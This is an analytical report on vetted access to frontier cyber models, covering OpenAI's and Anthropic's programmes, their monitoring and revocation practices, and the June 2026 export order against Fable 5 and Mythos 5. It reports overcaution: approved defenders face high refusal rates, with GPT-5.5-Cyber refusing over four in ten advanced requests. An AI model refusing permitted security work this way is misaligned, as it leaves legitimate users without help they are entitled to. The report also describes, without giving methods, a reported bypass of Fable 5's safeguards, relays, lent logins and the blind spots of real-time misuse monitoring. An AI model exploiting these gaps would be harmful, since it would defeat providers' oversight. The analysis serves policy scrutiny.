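OpenAI is stricter with government customers than with its security partners. Government customers may not resell the access, pass other people's requests through it or let third parties use it downstream. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 security partners, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, and allows partners to build the models into their products and services.

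OpenAI says that a partner's access does not pass to the partner's customers. That rule is clear when a consultant uses the model and delivers a report, but less clear when the model is built into a product. If customers can type their own questions into the product, they may get much of what the model can do without a login, and only the partner's own filters would stop them.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

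To catch diversion, a provider has to look at what vetted users do. Their sessions can include a client's private code or unpatched software flaws, which a tester may have promised the client not to share.

Advanced Account Security automatically excludes a user's conversations from training. But in late October, OpenAI emailed individual members that from 29 November it would use their Daybreak Blue sessions to improve its models and strengthen safeguards against misuse, even if they had opted out. Infobae points out that this contradicts the promise of a setting that individuals had been required to turn on.

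Researchers objected that their unreported bugs and techniques would become training data, and some worried about training a competitor to their own businesses. A monitoring program may scan a session without storing it, but a model trained on the session could, in rare cases, repeat part of it to a stranger. That could leak an unpatched flaw even if no one had misused an account.

OpenAI sent a second email promising a way to opt out. Fouad Matin, who leads safety work at OpenAI, told Johnson in November that members could still opt out of training, and that the company had meant to say it could use the data for safety purposes when high-risk activity occurred.

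Misuse detectors also have to be trained on examples, so "safety purposes" could still include training a detector on a researcher's session. When Infobae published its article, OpenAI had not explained whether it would filter out unfixed flaws, how long it would keep the sessions, or whether people would read them. Business customers were never affected, so an independent researcher has less privacy than one doing the same work at a large firm.

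Large customers often ask for zero data retention as well as an opt-out from training. OpenAI allows it with GPT-6 Cyber only if the customer sets up Private Safety Processing. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards likewise pair zero data retention with automated monitoring. A program can check each request as it passes and raise an alarm without storing the text.

Such monitoring can stop only the misuse it detects at the time. If a provider learns in December how a gang disguises its requests, the provider can't search requests from November for the same trick. Misuse spread over many small requests is also harder to detect unless the program keeps some record that links them.

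### Anthropic's programme compared

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program starts from the organisation, while OpenAI built much of its programme around individuals:

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Application | By an individual or an organisation | Once, by an owner or administrator for the whole organisation |
| Levels | Blue and Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Three tiers, the upper two normally limited to 75 and 25 users per organisation |
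| Stored data | Separate from cyber approval, with an extra condition for GPT-6 Cyber | Required, though some customers keep an earlier exception |
| Work for clients | Partners may build the model into services but keep the access | Needs separate approval |

When access goes through an organisation, there is an employer who might notice something odd and a company to sue, neither of which exists with an individual. But an organisation also brings in colleagues whom the provider may never have checked. Anthropic's caps help because a firm with 25 places that gives one to an outsider has one fewer for its own testers.

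OpenAI's autumn changes move it closer to Anthropic. Ending individuals' API access means that anyone who wants to connect a program to an exempted model must apply as a business. OpenAI's newest model is open only to organisations on a short list. These restrictions hurt independent researchers most, since they may have no company to apply through.

### Honest users locked out

Approved researchers can lose access without doing anything wrong, as some did because of OpenAI's verification fault. Anyone who loses access because of the login settings, for example because they no longer have a qualifying key, must pass the identity check again and may still be refused.

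According to the help page, support staff cannot override a failed verification or tell applicants which check they failed. A member who loses a physical key and has no other way in can use a saved recovery key after a 48-hour wait. A member who loses every key may lose the account permanently.

OpenAI's 48-hour wait for account recovery is long for a researcher responding to an attack. It stops a thief with a stolen recovery key from getting in immediately, so shortening it would make theft easier. Teams can avoid the problem by giving more than one person access.

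Approved users still get refusals. Defenders had been reporting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than four in ten of the advanced requests. Justicz complained in November that OpenAI seemed to have weakened Blue. One reason may be that OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, so they have to choose a less capable model to get fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working on this.

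Security professionals also complain that these limits restrict their work while attackers use open-weight models with the refusals removed. This is a good argument for Blue, because if a free model can already find the same bugs, a slow identity check delays only the defender. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, can reportedly build complete exploits.

The argument is weaker for Red, because OpenAI's stated reason for offering those models is that they do more. It claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks that Astra doesn't refuse. If that is right, and Astra is well ahead of the open-weight models, a leaked Red login gives an attacker capabilities that a downloaded model does not. The gap shrinks with each new open-weight release, so a restriction that made sense in November may protect very little a year later.

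### Counts of revoked accounts

Neither company appears to have published how many verified accounts it has revoked, why, or how long it took to act. OpenAI explains how an account can lose access but gives no figures, even for its own verification fault.

The total number of revoked accounts would not help much in judging a provider's enforcement. Suppose 10 of 5,000 verified accounts are in the wrong hands, and a monitoring system catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest users. If the provider revoked every flagged account, it would revoke about 58, and about 50 of those would belong to honest users. It could still report the 58 revocations as proof of strict enforcement.

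To separate these cases, a provider could report how many accounts it removed for a missing security key, a failed identity check, lending out a login or an actual attack, and how many it restored on appeal. If it restored a large share, its checks would look too crude. If it removed almost none for lending, either vetted users rarely lend their logins or the provider cannot detect when they do.

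A provider could estimate how many diverted accounts it misses by comparing its own monitoring with outside tips. Suppose monitoring finds 40 in a year, tips identify 20, and 8 accounts are on both lists. Monitoring then caught 8 of the 20 accounts identified by tips, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all diverted accounts, its 40 are 40% of the total, so there were about 100 and the two methods together missed about 48. Careless users are more likely to turn up on both lists, so the true total is probably higher.

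Response times matter because the changes since June mostly make accounts harder to take over and do less to limit what someone can do once inside. An outsider misusing a Red account might get part of one exploit if OpenAI usually closes such accounts within an hour, but could collect dozens if it takes two weeks, as long as the hobbyists reportedly had with Mythos Preview.

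## The June 2026 order to cut foreign nationals off from two Claude models

A provider normally revokes an account, a key or an organisation's approval, all of which it has on record. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two Claude models. Anthropic had no record of its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer. The order stayed in force for 18 days.

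Fable 5 was on ordinary sale, while Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for members of Project Glasswing. The order therefore affected both ordinary access and a restricted tier on the same evening.

### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and said at launch that they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and passed risky requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted.

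The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that this included the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no licence that evening, so it could not lawfully serve anyone the letter covered.

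Anthropic attributed the order to a report that outside researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and it disputed that the method was dangerous. Neither of its two posts about the order mentions a China-linked group's suspected access to Mythos 5, which the Washington Examiner had reported as the reason for the restrictions.

| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
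| 9 June | Launch | All customers | Glasswing members |
| 12 June | Commerce issues the order | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations | Nobody | Listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the order | Nobody yet | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | All customers | Some US organisations, with others to follow |

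The 26 June exemption dropped nationality as the test for access to Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick's second letter waived the licence for organisations named in an annex "and their foreign national employees". It also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could act on the annex because it already granted Mythos 5 to organisations by name. It had no such list for Fable 5, which the letter left blocked.

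### Why Anthropic switched off everyone

The first letter restricted the models by place and by person. Anthropic could have enforced the restriction by place fairly quickly, since it already refuses to sell in some countries, including China. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic may ban accounts created in unsupported places. Blocking every foreign network address would not have stopped everyone abroad, as the Chinese resale trade shows, but Americans at home would have kept access.

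Restricting by person was much harder. A Canadian engineer in Seattle and her American colleague might have the same employer, the same kind of bank card and the same network address. Nothing Anthropic normally held would have told them apart:

| What Anthropic could look up | Why it does not settle nationality |
|---|---|
| Account and email address | Anyone can open an account |
| Payment card | Foreign residents have American cards, and free users need no card |
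| Network address | It gives a rough location, which a private network can disguise |
| Business registration | It describes the company, not the staff |
| Photo ID, where Anthropic had asked for one | Many accepted documents do not show citizenship |

Anthropic had begun checking identity documents in April, but it asked only some users and accepted driving licences. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that licences in most US states don't show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them.

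Even a passport would not always have been enough to prove eligibility. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal category of "foreign person" excludes lawful residents of the United States as well as its citizens. An American passport would have proved that its holder was eligible, but someone with an Indian passport would also have needed to show a residence permit.

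Anthropic also couldn't see who many of the users were. When a company builds Claude into a sales tool or a program that runs by itself, Anthropic sees the company's API key instead of the person asking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised firms to work out which of their foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, directly or through such tools. Only the customers could do this, and a large firm could hardly finish it in an evening.

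Checking everyone would have taken far longer. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Suppose 100 million of them had sent in documents, software had settled 99% of the cases, and staff had spent five minutes on each of the rest. That would be about 83,000 hours of work, or 580 people working eight hours a day for 18 days. The estimate leaves out the time needed to build the system and to check the people behind API keys.

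Anthropic could instead have left the models off and restored access to each person who proved they were eligible. Many Americans might have regained access within two or three weeks, and Anthropic would not have had to check everyone. It does not appear to have tried this. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained only that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It was also negotiating to have the order lifted, which would make checking eligibility this way unnecessary. Switching off an entire product may also have put more pressure on the government, though nothing public suggests that this was Anthropic's reason.

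Anthropic probably knew which of its own staff were foreign nationals, because American employers have to check that new employees may work in the country. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. If Anthropic followed the order to the letter, its foreign staff could not use Fable 5 until Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, even while colleagues were working on the model's new safeguards.

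One advantage of a complete shutdown over sorting users by nationality was that it also cut off relays, which two years of bans had not done. Someone in Shanghai who reached Fable 5 through a relay might have been using an account opened by an American, and a nationality check on the account holder would have approved it.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Nationality mattered inside the United States because of the rule on "deemed exports". If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Brazilian employee there, that legally counts as an export to Brazil. The law firm Steptoe explains that, once the models fell under export control, giving a foreign national in the country access to them also counted as an export. Anthropic would have needed licences covering all its foreign users.

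Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers a hosted model. It applies when someone releases technology or source code, but a Fable 5 user only sends a question and gets an answer. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can partly work out the source code from it.

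That last exclusion matters because the government's best argument may be distillation. If a rival can copy a model's abilities from enough of its answers, giving access could amount to giving away the technology. The essay argues that providing object code does not count as a release just because someone could laboriously copy it, so providing a model's answers should not either. This argument is weaker for customers like Alibaba, whose operators made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude by July, than for someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

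Rozenshtein considers a narrower argument that an answer containing attack code might itself qualify as technology, which the export rules define to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. The government could then restrict dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, it would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

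The government's own record also counts against the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests they did not already cover it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter applied equally to civilians in countries such as Norway.

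On the other side, the export lawyer Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also defended issuing it without a review by other departments, saying this kind of letter did not require one.

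Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models. But its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the order followed no transparent process with clear technical grounds, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

The legal objections to the order look stronger than the defence, but they did not restore customers' access in June. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, 11 days into the shutdown. Commerce lifted the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether access to a model counts as an export.

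### What changed when the models returned

Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the 30 June letter that dropped the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the change followed security commitments from Anthropic.

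Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, to quickly report serious ways around those safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common industry security standard. It had already trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. For the first week, most subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

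None of these measures checks nationality. New privacy terms that took effect on 8 July let Anthropic collect identity documents and face data from some users. Anthropic had published the terms on 8 June, four days before the order, and one of its engineers said they had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos, but they still led to speculation that the company was preparing to sort users by citizenship. The terms apply only to consumer accounts, not to the business customers whose staff were hardest to identify.

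Anthropic now sells a later version, Fable 5.2, on its paid plans and through three cloud platforms, and its availability notice does not mention nationality. If Commerce sent the same letter today, Anthropic would probably have to switch that model off for everyone too.

The government kept more influence over the restricted tier. After the order ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing members, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5 back. In the exemption letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

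### Revoking access along recorded lines

The order covered everyone outside the United States as well as foreign nationals within it. Anthropic also cut off people the order did not cover, mainly American citizens and permanent residents in the United States, because it could not tell them apart from the foreign nationals there. They lost access to the models for about 18 days.

The shutdown could have done more harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, probably including Mythos Preview for Glasswing members. Even so, security experts led by Alex Stamos complained in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The damage to trust abroad may last longer. Lawfare reports that a Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls.

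A provider can quickly revoke access for one group only if it recorded who belonged to that group when people enrolled. A provider that recorded only each customer's organisation can cut off one firm in minutes without affecting others, but it would first have to collect more information to cut off everyone with a particular nationality, profession or former employer.

Providers may not know the nationality of everyone in their verified tiers either, but these tiers are small enough to check. OpenAI has accepted a driving licence from an individual member of Daybreak, so it may not know that person's nationality. Anthropic takes one application for a whole organisation, so it may have seen only one person's ID for a firm with 75 approved users. Re-checking 3,000 verified users at five minutes each would take 250 hours, about a week's work for six people. A provider could pause the exemption,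 leave ordinary access running, and restore the exemption as each user answered.

Recording nationality in advance would be faster, but the provider would have to hold sensitive information about every user for an order that might never come. The next order might also concern something other than nationality, which the provider might not have recorded. Employers could keep the information instead and confirm on request which of their users were eligible. They usually know their employees' nationality, although a firm that had unknowingly hired a North Korean under a stolen American identity would confirm that person as an American.
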